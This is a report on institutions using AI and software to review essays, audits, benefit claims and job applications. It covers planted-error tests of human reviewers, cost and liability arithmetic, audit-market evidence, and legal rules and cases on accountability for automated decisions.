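An institution can test its reviewers by attaching wrong machine verdicts to some files whose correct verdicts it knows and mixing those files into the normal workload. It counts how many of the wrong verdicts the reviewers catch, and withdraws the test files before anyone acts on them. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%. The approximate 95% interval is:

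0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 50) = 0.26 to 0.54

If the machine makes 30 errors in 1,000 files, reviewers with this catch rate will find about 12 and miss about 18. The uncertainty in the catch rate puts the expected number missed between about 14 and 22.

The interval is accurate only if the 50 results are independent. If five reviewers each received ten planted errors, one careless reviewer could account for many of the misses. If results from the same reviewer had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to about 21% to 59%. Testing more reviewers, with fewer planted errors each, would give a better estimate for the whole institution.

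The test should also count how often reviewers overrule correct verdicts. In the same 1,000 files, the machine is right on 970. If reviewers overrule 2% of these, they introduce about 19 errors while fixing 12, so the final verdicts contain more errors than the machine's.

Many institutions already know their overrule rate, the share of machine verdicts that reviewers change. But a low rate can mean that the machine is good or that nobody is checking. In each of these cases, reviewers overrule 12 of 1,000 verdicts, all of them correctly:

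| Machine errors | Catch rate | Overrule rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 1.2% | 0 |
| 30 | 40% | 1.2% | 18 |
| 120 | 10% | 1.2% | 108 |

A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful either, since they may be overruling correct verdicts. To tell these cases apart, the institution needs to know what share of planted errors reviewers catch and to estimate how many errors the machine makes. It can get that estimate from a random sample like the one in Texas.

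The main weakness of planting errors, as with planting misstatements in accounts, is that they may be unrealistic. If they are more obvious than the machine's own mistakes, the catch rate will be too high. Reusing mistakes the machine has made is more realistic, but leaves out the kinds nobody has noticed. Running the test permanently makes reviewers less likely to be unusually alert during it, because they work under the same conditions whether or not a file is part of the test.

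### Losing the ability to check

People often learn to review work by doing that work themselves. A junior auditor who has matched hundreds of invoices to the books knows what an ordinary invoice looks like and may notice an unusual one. If software does the matching, the firm saves her time now but may lack a competent reviewer in ten years. ITPro reports that KPMG and PwC both cut their graduate recruitment in 2025, though it doesn't attribute the cuts to AI.

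Less experienced people also have the most to gain from AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that an LLM's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. The gains were much smaller when the LLM's output was biased. A manager who looks only at average results could therefore conclude that juniors with AI have caught up with experts, even though they may be much worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists far more often than very experienced ones.

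There is little direct evidence that using AI makes people lose skills or fail to acquire them. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises the concern that trainees who use LLMs only to get answers may not learn to reason independently, but it draws partly on opinion pieces and surveys. The FRC mentions the loss of human expertise as a risk to audit firms, then sets it aside because its guidance concerns the quality of individual audits.

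The decline could be slow enough to miss. Suppose experienced reviewers catch 60% of errors and inexperienced ones catch 30%. If 10% of the experienced reviewers leave each year and the firm replaces them with people who never learn to do the work unaided, the overall catch rate falls from 60% to about 48% in five years. Reviewers would also overrule the software less often, which the firm might take as a sign that the software was improving. Repeating the planted-error test every year would reveal the falling catch rate.

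A firm can also keep some work for juniors to do without AI. If they did 500 of its 10,000 files this way, at 20 minutes each, the work would take about 167 hours a year. If the firm chose the files at random and ran the machine on them separately, it could compare the two sets of verdicts and have a senior reviewer settle the differences. The juniors would get practice and feedback, and the firm would learn something about how often its machine is wrong.

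## What automated review saves and who bears its errors

Each case an institution sends to a human reviewer reduces the money it saves through automation. Sending fewer cases saves more but leaves more errors uncorrected, and those errors often harm people outside the institution. An institution can therefore benefit from automation that does more harm than good overall.

### The cost of a review

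The average cost of reviewing one case is:

cost = machine cost + (share sent to people × human cost) + (error rate × average loss per error)

Suppose a human reading costs $5, a machine reading costs $0.10, and a quarter of cases go to people after the machine reads them. A review then costs $0.10 + 0.25 × $5 = $1.35 on average before counting errors, $3.65 less than a human reading. If an average error costs $200, an increase in the error rate of 3.65/200, or about 1.8 percentage points, cancels the saving.

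| Average loss per error | Rise in the error rate that cancels the saving |
|---|---|
| $20 | 18 percentage points |
| $200 | 1.8 points |
| $2,000 | 0.18 points |
| $20,000 | 0.018 points (about 1 case in 5,500) |

The same machine could be a bargain for marking practice essays and a terrible deal for deciding who gets hospital care.

The formula leaves out setup costs. If a scoring engine needs 5,000 essays for each test question, each scored by two people at $5 a reading, those scores cost $50,000 per question. At a saving of $3.65 an answer, the engine has to score about 13,700 answers to recover that cost. A state can easily reach that volume, but a university course can't. An LLM with a rubric avoids most of this cost.

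### Who pays for the errors

Suppose the institution bears only $20 of each $200 loss, mainly by handling complaints, and students or claimants bear the other $180. If automation raises the error rate by 5 percentage points, the average effect per case is:

| | Institution | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper review | +$3.65 | $0 | +$3.65 |
| Extra errors | −$1.00 | −$9.00 | −$10.00 |
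| **Net effect** | **+$2.65** | **−$9.00** | **−$6.35** |

The institution would also send too few cases to people. In the earlier routing example of 1,000 answers, the first 100 human readings corrected 35 errors, the next 100 corrected 20, and the last 400 corrected only 12. If each error costs $200, even the last 400 readings are worthwhile, because they cost $2,000 and prevent $2,400 in losses. But an institution that bears only $20 per error would stop after the first 100, since the next 100 would cost it $500 and save it $400.

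Institutions often bear more of the harm from one kind of error than from the other. An insurer pays for a treatment it wrongly approves, but if it wrongly refuses one, the patient may go without care. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to tune its software to avoid wrongful approvals, even if that causes more wrongful refusals.

For auditors, the expensive mistake is a false pass. It mostly hurts investors, but the audit firm can also face lawsuits and fines, and its software supplier probably won't share those costs. In *AI*, an article from the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Jones and Highley (2026) expect suppliers' standard terms to exclude liability, though they note that nobody has tested the question yet.

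### What Texas saves

Scoring essays by hand would cost Texas an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and take four to five times as many human scorers, a spokesman for the state's education agency told KSAT. In spring 2024 the scoring engine's score was final for about 7 million answers, so the saving is at most about $2 to $3 per answer, and probably less because the state also tests students at other times of the year.

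This is the agency's own estimate, and it compares the engine with a system that Texas might never have paid for. Because Texas introduced the engine at the same time as many more written answers, the state may be spending no less on scoring than before. Part of the benefit is that students now write more in exams.

School districts bear some of the cost of checking the scores. About 51,000 of their requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2026 didn't lead to a higher score. At $50 each, those would have cost the districts about $2.6 million, or 13% to 17% of the state's estimated saving, plus the time staff spent choosing which tests to send. Not all of this was due to the engine, because people had set many of the disputed scores.

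Contract prices elsewhere are less informative. New Jersey is paying Cambium $58.7 million over two years, according to Government Technology, but that price covers both developing the new tests and scoring them.

### Appeals, compensation and published error rates

Free appeals help people who know that something went wrong. Texas districts paid about $190 in fees for each score they got raised in 2026, and Dallas said the fee had led it to send in fewer tests. A fee discourages hopeless requests, but it also discourages a request that has a 10% chance of letting a student graduate. But free appeals don't change the institution's incentives much. If an appeal costs the institution one more $5 reading, it still pays little for an error that costs a student $200. Appeals also do nothing about false passes.

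Compensation changes the incentives more. An institution that had to pay the full $200 for every error would have as much reason to avoid errors as the people those errors hurt. But it will only pay for errors that somebody can prove. If one error in five is proved, the institution would have to pay $1,000 for each of those to bear the full cost of all five. A payslip can show whether a benefit debt was real, but a grading error is hard to prove when two competent markers disagree about the essay. When a public body pays, the money comes from taxpayers, not the officials who chose the system. Australia and the Netherlands compensated people for wrongful benefit debts, but only years later.

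Publishing error rates can expose errors that nobody appeals, if the rates come from random samples. Publishing them works best when those being checked have a choice, as a company does with its auditor but a student doesn't with a state test.

Audit regulators publish something close to an error rate. Ho and Flook report that in 2025 inspections by the US regulator, the share of audits without enough evidence for the auditor's opinion was 5% at Deloitte and at EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. It was 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. The regulator inspected only 29 BDO audits, so the true rate for audits like these could be anywhere from about 20% to 53%, but even 20% would be well above the combined 8% for the Big Four. Because the regulator picks most audits for their risk, these rates don't apply to a firm's typical audit.

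Clients can also misread what regulators publish. The FRC had placed Grant Thornton outside the top tier of firms it supervises. Wendy Russell, the firm's UK head of audit, said some prospective clients mistook this for a league table position (The Irish Times, *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation as it tries to win top-tier*, 2026).

### Have audit fees fallen?

Grant Thornton UK audits the accounts of KPMG International, which coordinates KPMG's national firms. In 2025 KPMG International told Grant Thornton to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor if the fee didn't come down significantly, according to people familiar with the talks. The fee then fell from $416,000 to $357,000, as The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports. KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton already knew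 the business, so AI may not account for the whole cut.

KPMG sees "clear time-saving opportunities" in AI-based audits but declined to tell the Financial Times whether its own clients would pay less, according to The Irish Times. In its statement on the fee talks, KPMG said that developing and running AI systems can add costs.

Most companies' audit fees are still rising. The table's figures for American companies come from Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026). Those for British listed companies, banks and insurers come from the FRC's *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025), and those for smaller British companies come from the FRC's *SME Audit Market Study* (2026).

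| Client | Year | Average fee | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies that report to the securities regulator | 2025 | $3.36 million | +7% |
| UK listed companies, banks and insurers | 2024 | £1 million | +7% |
| UK small and medium-sized companies | 2024 | £21,200 | −4.5% |
| KPMG International | 2025 | $357,000 | −14% |

AI is unlikely to explain the fall in audit fees for smaller British companies. Firms outside the six largest do nearly nine in ten of these companies' audits, and the FRC found that smaller firms may lack the money and knowledge to adopt new technology. AI may still save money where fees have risen, because wages and inflation also push fees up, and fees might have risen faster without AI.

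Audit firms may be keeping the savings from AI or spending them. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, Law and Shen (2024) studied 648 American audit offices between 2011 and 2019 and found no evidence that audits became cheaper for clients when an office used AI. Partners they interviewed blamed the cost of the technology, the work auditing standards still required, and higher pay. That was before LLMs, but all three reasons still apply.

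Firms that bill by the hour also have a problem when work gets faster. A partner at the accounting firm RSM told Bloomberg Government's *AI Efficiency Gains Push Accounting Firms to Reimagine Pricing* that generative AI could cut the time for some tax reports from 20 hours to 10, including checking the output. At the median American rate of $170 an hour, the bill would fall from $3,400 to $1,700. A firm that wants to keep the $3,400 has to double its rate or charge for the report instead of the hours. (The median comes from a survey of mostly small firms.)

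Some newcomers do charge less. Christina Ho, a former board member of the US audit regulator, now works for Oath CPAs, a firm built around AI. She says in The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill* that Oath charges 25% less than traditional firms. Oath connects directly to clients' accounting and banking systems, tests every transaction and spreads the work over the year. Ho has an obvious interest in the comparison, and a lower price doesn't show that the audits are equally good.

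### Fewer auditors, or different ones

Law and Shen found that audit offices that hired AI staff ended up with 4.3% more auditor jobs than those that hadn't, mostly at junior and middle levels. Today's tools can do far more of a junior's work, so that result may not last.

Recent evidence on hiring is mixed. In 2025, almost 7% of the Big Four's job adverts in six English-speaking countries asked for AI skills, while just under 3% were for audit jobs (The Irish Times, 2026, *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors*). But these figures exclude trainees, and audit's share had been falling for years. PwC's US chief executive says the firm is hiring fewer junior accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). Its UK chief expects the sector's hiring of young people to recover (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*).

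KPMG plans to cut about 440 assistant managers from its UK audit business because too few people are leaving voluntarily, the firm says in City AM's *As KPMG looks to cut hundreds of staff, expect more layoffs*. A recruiter quoted in the article also cites pressure on fees and AI that reduces the work. These causes are hard to separate because firms usually cut staff when business is slow, whether or not they have new software.

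PwC UK is giving up some of the possible savings. Its chief people officer, Phillippa O'Connor, says in The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026) that the firm has kept some routine work for juniors so they learn the judgement they will need as managers.

### Why queues may not get shorter

If each review costs $1.35 instead of $5, an institution can handle 3.7 times as many cases for the same money. It may need to, because LLMs can also increase the number of applications. Suppose an application takes $100 worth of effort to prepare and has a 5% chance of winning $1,000. The expected prize is $50, so it isn't worth applying. If an LLM cuts the effort to $10, applying becomes worthwhile. The additional applications will mostly be weak, because people with a good chance were applying anyway.

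Human reviewers then become the bottleneck. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims a week, sends a quarter of them to human reviewers, and has kept only enough reviewers to read 300. If claims rise to 1,400 a week, 350 need a person, and the backlog grows by 50 each week. After a year, 2,600 claims are waiting, nearly nine weeks' work. The machine still decides the other 1,050 claims a week immediately, so the typical wait looks short even though the difficult cases wait two months.

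There is some evidence that cheaper checking attracts more requests. When Texas began rescoring borderline essays for free, some districts used the money they saved to submit other tests for rescoring. But applications and submissions often increase for other reasons. PwC UK received 60,000 applications for 2,000 entry-level places, 35% more than the year before, and The Irish Times links the rise to a shortage of graduate jobs, not to applications written by AI. Submissions to the AAAI conference had also doubled before anyone saw its AI reviews.

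A longer queue can be useful if reviewers can still tell the good submissions from the bad ones. O'Connor says the extra applicants let PwC raise its standards, and a conference that attracts more good papers can publish a better selection.

### Large firms and small ones

A tool that costs £10 million to build adds £1,000 to the cost of each audit for a firm that does 10,000 of them, but £50,000 for a firm that does 200. AI therefore gives large firms an advantage. In 2024 the Big Four earned 98% of the audit fees from the FTSE 350, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. All 29 companies in the index that changed auditor that year moved from one Big Four firm to another.

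The Big Four were dominant long before LLMs, and their share of fees in the United States has stayed close to 70% for two decades, according to Ideagen. But AI could make their dominance harder to challenge. *Auditors told they cannot blame AI for failures*, in Scottish Financial News, reports that KPMG's US firm credits its AI platform with winning an audit from a competitor. Jones and Highley say that much of the market outside the six largest firms is waiting to see what happens before investing.

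Smaller firms can buy ready-made tools instead. These cost much less, but the firm has to accept the method built into the software, as Christina Ho points out. If hundreds of firms use the same product, they may all miss the same kind of misstatement.

Large institutions depend on suppliers too, because only a few companies make the leading LLMs. A supplier may withdraw a model that the institution has tested, which is probably a bigger danger than a price rise. If the price of the machine reading in the first example went up tenfold, to $1, the saving would still be $2.75. But having two people read 1,000 cases to test a replacement model would cost $10,000, which is trivial for a state but expensive for a university department. The institution may also have few other suppliers to choose from. Cambium and Pearson, for example, have both worked on the state tests in Texas and in New Jersey.

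### A race to the bottom?

According to ot.gr, Russell has warned that competition to offer the fastest and cheapest automated audit could become a race to the bottom. Her concern is plausible because neither the company that pays for an audit nor the investors who rely on it can easily see how thorough it was. An audit firm that does less work can therefore charge less without appearing worse.

KPMG replies that AI's most likely and most powerful effect on audits will be to improve their quality. Law and Shen give this some support, finding that offices that used AI gave more accurate opinions on whether clients could stay in business, and that their clients had fewer serious restatements. But worldwide, the share of inspected audits with at least one problem rose from 26% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, according to *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*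 (Ho, 2026). Nobody has shown that AI caused the rise, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that audits are improving everywhere.

Average audit fees are still rising at large companies, so a general price war doesn't seem to have started. Some buyers are also wary of AI. In a survey by the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a research group for large audit firms, 23% of audit committee chairs, who appoint and oversee auditors, had only "limited" confidence in it. If fees do fall, the effect on audit quality will depend on how firms use the hours they save. A firm that saves 500 hours on matching invoices could spend 200 of them challenging management's forecasts and still cut its fee.

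## Who is accountable for an automated verdict

When an automated verdict is wrong, asking who is accountable can mean asking four things: who had a duty to get the verdict right, who has to explain it, who is liable (must pay for the harm or face a penalty), and who has the power to change it. Each may be a different party. A vendor that caused the mistake may be unable to change the verdict, and the official who can change it may not know how the software reached it.

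### One wrong mark, five parties

In this invented case, an AI developer supplies an LLM to a software vendor, which uses it to build an essay-marking product and sells that to a university. In March the developer updates the model. The new version sometimes misses footnotes and marks down well-sourced essays for lack of evidence. A lecturer signs off 200 marks in an afternoon. One student gets 58 instead of 63 and loses her place on a master's course that required 60.

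| | Getting it right | Explaining it | Paying for the harm | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI developer** | Tests the model, but not on this marking guide | Rarely reveals its training data | Has no contract with the student | Can fix the model, but not the mark |
| **Vendor** | Should test each new version | Knows what instructions it gives the model | Limits its liability by contract | Can re-mark the essays if the university asks |
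| **University** | Should test the product on its own essays | Deals with the student, but may not know the reason | Is the student's most obvious target | Can change the mark |
| **Lecturer** | Signs off the mark | Can explain it only if she read the essay | May face discipline | Can change the mark before it is final |
| **Student** | Relies on the others | Has to ask | Bears whatever nobody else pays | Can only appeal |

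The duty to get the mark right can end up with no one, even when no one has done anything obviously unreasonable. The vendor tested its product in January, before the update. The university relied on the vendor's figures, and the lecturer assumed that the university had checked them. If the vendor treats its instructions to the model as a trade secret, the university also has little to tell the student.

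A vendor can be liable for much less than the university that uses its software. Suppose the fault costs 300 students £1,000 each, and the vendor's contract limits its liability to its annual fee of £40,000. If the university compensates all the students, it can recover only £40,000 of the £300,000. The students may have no claim against the vendor themselves. A new EU directive makes producers liable for defective software sold from 9 December 2026, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not the loss of a university place.

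The university can correct the mark, but it may not want to reopen it. In England and Wales, the ombudsman for student complaints can't review academic judgement. That rule makes sense when a lecturer has assessed an essay, but it is much less clear that it should protect an LLM's mark that the lecturer barely looked at.

### What audit regulators require

Accountability is clearer in auditing, at least on paper. The FRC stated alongside its March 2026 AI guidance that "the human auditor is always accountable". In the UK that means both the firm and the Responsible Individual, the person licensed to sign the opinion. Mark Babington, who runs the FRC's work on standards, told the Financial Times that auditors must be able to explain how they used a tool, challenge its output and stand behind the evidence, according to The Irish Times.

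India's audit regulator took the same position in August 2026. According to Financial Express, it called the auditor's responsibility "non-delegable" and said that nobody could use technology to explain away a wrong conclusion. It also told firms not to rely on a vendor's accuracy claims without evaluating the tool themselves. The effort put into evaluation should match the risk, so an agent that selects and tests audit samples needs more scrutiny than a translation tool.

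In the United States, the PCAOB holds the partner in charge responsible for an audit, whatever tools the team uses. Its newest rules on technology-assisted analysis apply to audits of financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025. Among other things, they require auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that comes through the client and to follow up on items that an analysis picks out. The rules cover data analysis in general, not just LLMs. Most of the first audits under them cover 2026, so inspection results will take a while to appear.

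An audit firm answers for tools it can't fully examine. The FRC acknowledges that firms usually can't obtain an LLM's training data and may not see the internal logic of other components they buy. It doesn't forbid such tools, but says firms may need to test their outputs more. It also suggests monitoring updates and approving a tool again if an update materially changes its performance. These steps would have caught the footnote problem in the university example if someone had told the university about the update.

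Accountability also depends on someone finding the mistakes. Board Agenda notes that the FRC issued its March statement a week after announcing fewer inspections and more reliance on firms' own quality systems. The government had also decided against further audit reform. Since July 2026 the FRC has had two more ways to resolve a suspected breach, including an accelerated procedure, according to Mondaq's *Financial Reporting Council Updates Its Audit Enforcement Procedure*. Quicker procedures could let it pursue more cases, but they don't help with errors that are never reported or found by inspectors.

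Other regulators say much the same. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British banks and insurers, published examples of good practice with AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the message is that firms can't outsource responsibility to vendors or models. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the FCA expects a firm to be able to say who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for it.

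### When an auditor's AI gives advice

An auditor must also be free to give an unfavourable opinion. On 16 November 2026 the FRC published guidance on what auditors may do with things their technology discovers about a client. According to Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, it explains existing ethical rules and adds no new ones. It covers both passing on insights and giving a client access to tools that generate them, and it names four threats:

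- Management: the auditor's insights in effect give it a part in running the company.
- Self-review: the auditor ends up checking something that rests on its own advice.
- Self-interest: the auditor appears to be showing off its technology to win more work.
- Familiarity: regular insights on unrelated subjects make the auditor look too close to management.

Suppose an agent reads all of a client's contracts and finds that one manager can approve his own payments and that the company pays too much for electricity. If the weakness in payment controls is serious, auditing standards require the auditor to report it, and doing so doesn't threaten the auditor's independence. The electricity bill has little to do with whether the accounts are right. Mentioning it once may be harmless, but an audit firm that regularly finds savings for its client starts to look like a consultant.

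The test of auditor independence is how the auditor's relationship with the client would look to an objective, reasonable and informed outsider. The FRC doesn't expect auditors to document an assessment of every insight. Umesh (2026) reports in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* that the risk to independence is greater when the work behind an insight isn't part of the audit. It may be hard to tell which work is part of the audit when an AI agent reads everything in one pass.

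### Can a partner answer for work nobody could repeat?

Suppose an AI audit like KPMG's experiment takes 100,000 steps. If a person needed 30 seconds to read each one, reading them all would take more than 800 hours. A partner who signs the opinion will see only a tiny part of the work.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light appeared to show that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The valve was stuck open, and much of the blame fell on the operators.

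Regulators can reasonably reply that partners have never repeated all the work they sign for, because large audits involve many people. Auditing standards require records that would let an experienced outside auditor understand what the team did and why, but they don't require the partner to redo the work. A partner can also demand more evidence or refuse to sign, whereas a nuclear operator can't walk away during an accident. Firms would also have less reason to test the software if they could blame it for mistakes.

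This reply works better for firms than for individual partners. If a central team chose the model and wrote its instructions, and the firm cut the budget for human work to match, a partner who refuses to use the tool may have no other way to finish the audit. Agents also differ from junior staff in that a hundred of them running on one LLM may all make the same mistake, while a hundred juniors will make a variety. A partner can also ask a junior why she excluded a contract. The FRC suggests that tools could show the model's chain of thought, but that doesn't always reflect what produced the answer.

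It is fair to blame a partner for an error she had the time, evidence and authority to find. If the records of excluded contracts were available and she never looked at a sample, she should answer for that. The firm should answer for a fault that only testing the tool could have revealed. Elish's argument is therefore a reason to match blame to control, but it doesn't justify ending human sign-off.

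### Automated decisions about individuals in Europe

People who receive a grade or a loan decision have some legal rights. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may not normally subject someone to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

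The word "solely" could let an institution easily avoid this right by adding a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture isn't enough. The catch rates described earlier would be good evidence of whether a review is more than that.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay loans. It argued that it made no decisions, because the bank decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges worried that people would otherwise lack protection, because the bank could say it didn't know how the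 score worked and the agency could say it hadn't refused anyone.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores exams or benefit claims, but only if the institution follows the score. An institution that often departs from the score would be in a stronger position.

In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. The court said a complicated formula would not be enough, and suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might help. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then balances the two sides'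 rights.

That kind of explanation suits a credit score, because a customer who is told "With one fewer missed payment, you would have passed" knows what to check. It works less well for an essay, which has no single number to change. But in 2017, in a case brought by a trainee accountant in Ireland, the same court ruled that exam answers and an examiner's comments are personal data. Candidates can therefore generally ask for a copy, though they can't use data protection law to correct their answers afterwards.

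In the EU, Article 22 bans significant automated decisions, with some exceptions. The UK loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, UK organisations have been able to make such decisions on most legal grounds, with stricter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The Act treats a decision as automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement".

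### The EU AI Act in education

The EU AI Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk. In education, these include systems that decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, or monitor tests for cheating. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

A company that supplies a marking system will have to manage the system's risks, examine its training data, document how it works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. A school that uses the system must follow the supplier's instructions and assign people with the training and authority to oversee it. The school must also tell students about the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The Act also entitles people to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects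 them.

A system may fall outside the high-risk category if it only does a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished, for example by correcting the spelling in a lecturer's feedback. But a university that uses a general-purpose chatbot to mark exams, which is the cheapest way to start automated marking, could legally become the provider and take on the supplier's much heavier duties.

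Financial audits aren't on the high-risk list. Article 22 and the right to an explanation protect only individuals, so neither helps a company that gets a wrong audit opinion.

### Secret scores for Houston's teachers

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, so people rely on older rights to challenge automated decisions. Houston's school district bought scores from a private company, SAS, whose statistical model (not an LLM) estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district used the scores in dismissal decisions. Teachers sued, and their expert testified that nobody could check a score without the company's secret formulas and code.

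In 2017 a federal judge let a due-process claim by teachers go to trial because they had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were right. The school district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could independently verify. The judge didn't decide whether the scores were wrong. The constitutional right to due process binds only public bodies, not private employers or insurers.

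A system's design can prevent people from correcting its errors, as this case shows. The district had told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, at considerable cost, and might change everyone else's scores. A teacher could therefore prove an error and still be unable to get the score changed.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched American case, Derek Mobley sued the vendor Workday in 2023, rather than the employers that used its recruitment software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs with those employers and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no person had read his application (Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*). The timing doesn't prove that AI judged him, since a simple rule or a scheduled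 email could also send a rejection at night.

The case relies on disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its results even if nobody intended to discriminate. For example, if a tool shortlists 30% of applicants under 40 and 20% of older ones, the older group's rate is two-thirds of the younger group's. US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. An employer can defend a practice by showing a good job-related reason for it. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a 2025 executive order restricted the federal employment regulator's use of this principle, which makes private lawsuits more important.

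Workday says it sells software and its customers make the hiring decisions. SCHUFA made a similar argument about banks. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination (ITPro, *'The claims in the suit are false'*). In June 2026 she let most of the claims under California law proceed, even for people who live and applied elsewhere, because the plaintiffs alleged that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California (Duane Morris). Workday denies the allegations and says its software looks only at qualifications.

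Lin hasn't yet decided whether to allow a class action, although ITPro describes the June ruling as clearing the way for one. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the applicants asked for class status in September 2026, arguing that cost and complexity make individual lawsuits unrealistic. They have a point. If a statistical analysis costs $500,000, one rejected applicant can't pay for it, but 15,000 could share it for about $33 each.

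The plaintiffs also argue that Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers, so a court can decide for everyone at once whether that technology discriminates. Workday replied on 10 November that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer turns them on and configures them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also asked Judge Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim, saying there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them.

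Workday adds that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that didn't. That comparison doesn't show much, because most job applications end that way. Comparing success rates for older and younger applicants with similar qualifications would be more useful, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

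Even if the applicants win, the ruling would establish only that a vendor can be liable for discrimination, not that it is liable for every wrong score. Some states also regulate employers directly. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### What a usable appeal needs

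People can't contest a verdict if they don't know a machine was involved. Experts think this may be one reason American courts have seen so few cases about hiring software (Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*). The FCA expects banks and insurers to make sure customers understand when AI plays a role, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. The notice has to arrive while an appeal can still help, because a student who learns in October how the university marked her essay may already have lost her place.

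The reasons must be specific enough to dispute. The student in the earlier example has no specific claim to answer if the university tells her only that her essay lacks evidence. If it tells her that the marker found no sources in the second section, she can point to six footnotes there.

A second review should be done by someone who hasn't seen the first verdict, has the power to change it and doesn't lose money by doing so. Running an essay through the same software again would probably repeat the error, and another model may make the same one. Sometimes the reviewer will need to be a specialist. In its guidance on reviewing AI outputs, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) says that auditors' general expertise may be enough for some tools but not for others.

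An appeal also must not take too much time or money. Texas charges districts $50 for an unsuccessful rescore, and Medicare patients in the WISeR pilot can't appeal formally until after the treatment. An ill person may need someone to appeal on her behalf. Free appeals attract weak cases, but an institution can screen those quickly.

Finally, a successful appeal should lead the institution to look for everyone else the same fault affected. Suppose the footnote fault affected 300 of 8,000 essays. If a tenth of those students appeal and all of them win, the university corrects 30 marks and 270 stay wrong. If the university knows which 1,000 essays the faulty version marked, it can have people re-mark those at £5 each, for £5,000. Otherwise it would have to re-mark all 8,000 for £40,000, and it will be tempted to correct only the 30.

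### Records that make correction possible

To find those 1,000 essays, the university needs a record of which version marked each one. Other records answer other questions about a disputed verdict:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Version of the model, its settings and its instructions | Which other cases the same fault may have affected |
| The input exactly as the model received it | Whether a page or footnote went missing on the way |
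| The full output, including any score and cited evidence | What the machine concluded before anyone changed it |
| Who reviewed it, what they saw and for how long | Whether the human check was more than a signature |
| Each human change and the reason for it | Whether the person or the machine introduced the error |
| The notice, any appeal and the result | Whether similar complaints keep succeeding |

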